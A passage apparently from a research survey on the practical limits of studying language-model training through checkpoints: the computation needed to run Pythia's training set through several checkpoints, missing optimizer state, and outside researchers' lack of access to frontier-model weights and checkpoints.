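One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Running text through a model takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so passing the whole training set through seven checkpoints would take more than twice as much computation as training the model. Biderman and colleagues reduced the computation in their study by using only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence. Eichin and colleagues say that calculating their gradient measures for Pythia's whole training set would be infeasible.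 A developer can check only a small set of sensitive passages, but then has to know in advance which passages matter.

Access is a bigger problem for outside researchers. The pretraining studies in this section used models with at most 12 billion parameters, because those models have public checkpoints. Even Pythia's files lack the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues had to leave out one part of each weight update and estimate another. Anyone can fine-tune a model with downloadable weights and save new checkpoints, but this doesn't recover the earlier ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, are much harder to fine-tune than comparable open models, and Barez and colleagues note that OpenAI has not fully disclosed the training that made them so. Outside researchers usually have neither the weights nor the checkpoints of the strongest models, so they can't test whether a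 warning sign found in a small open model also works in those models.
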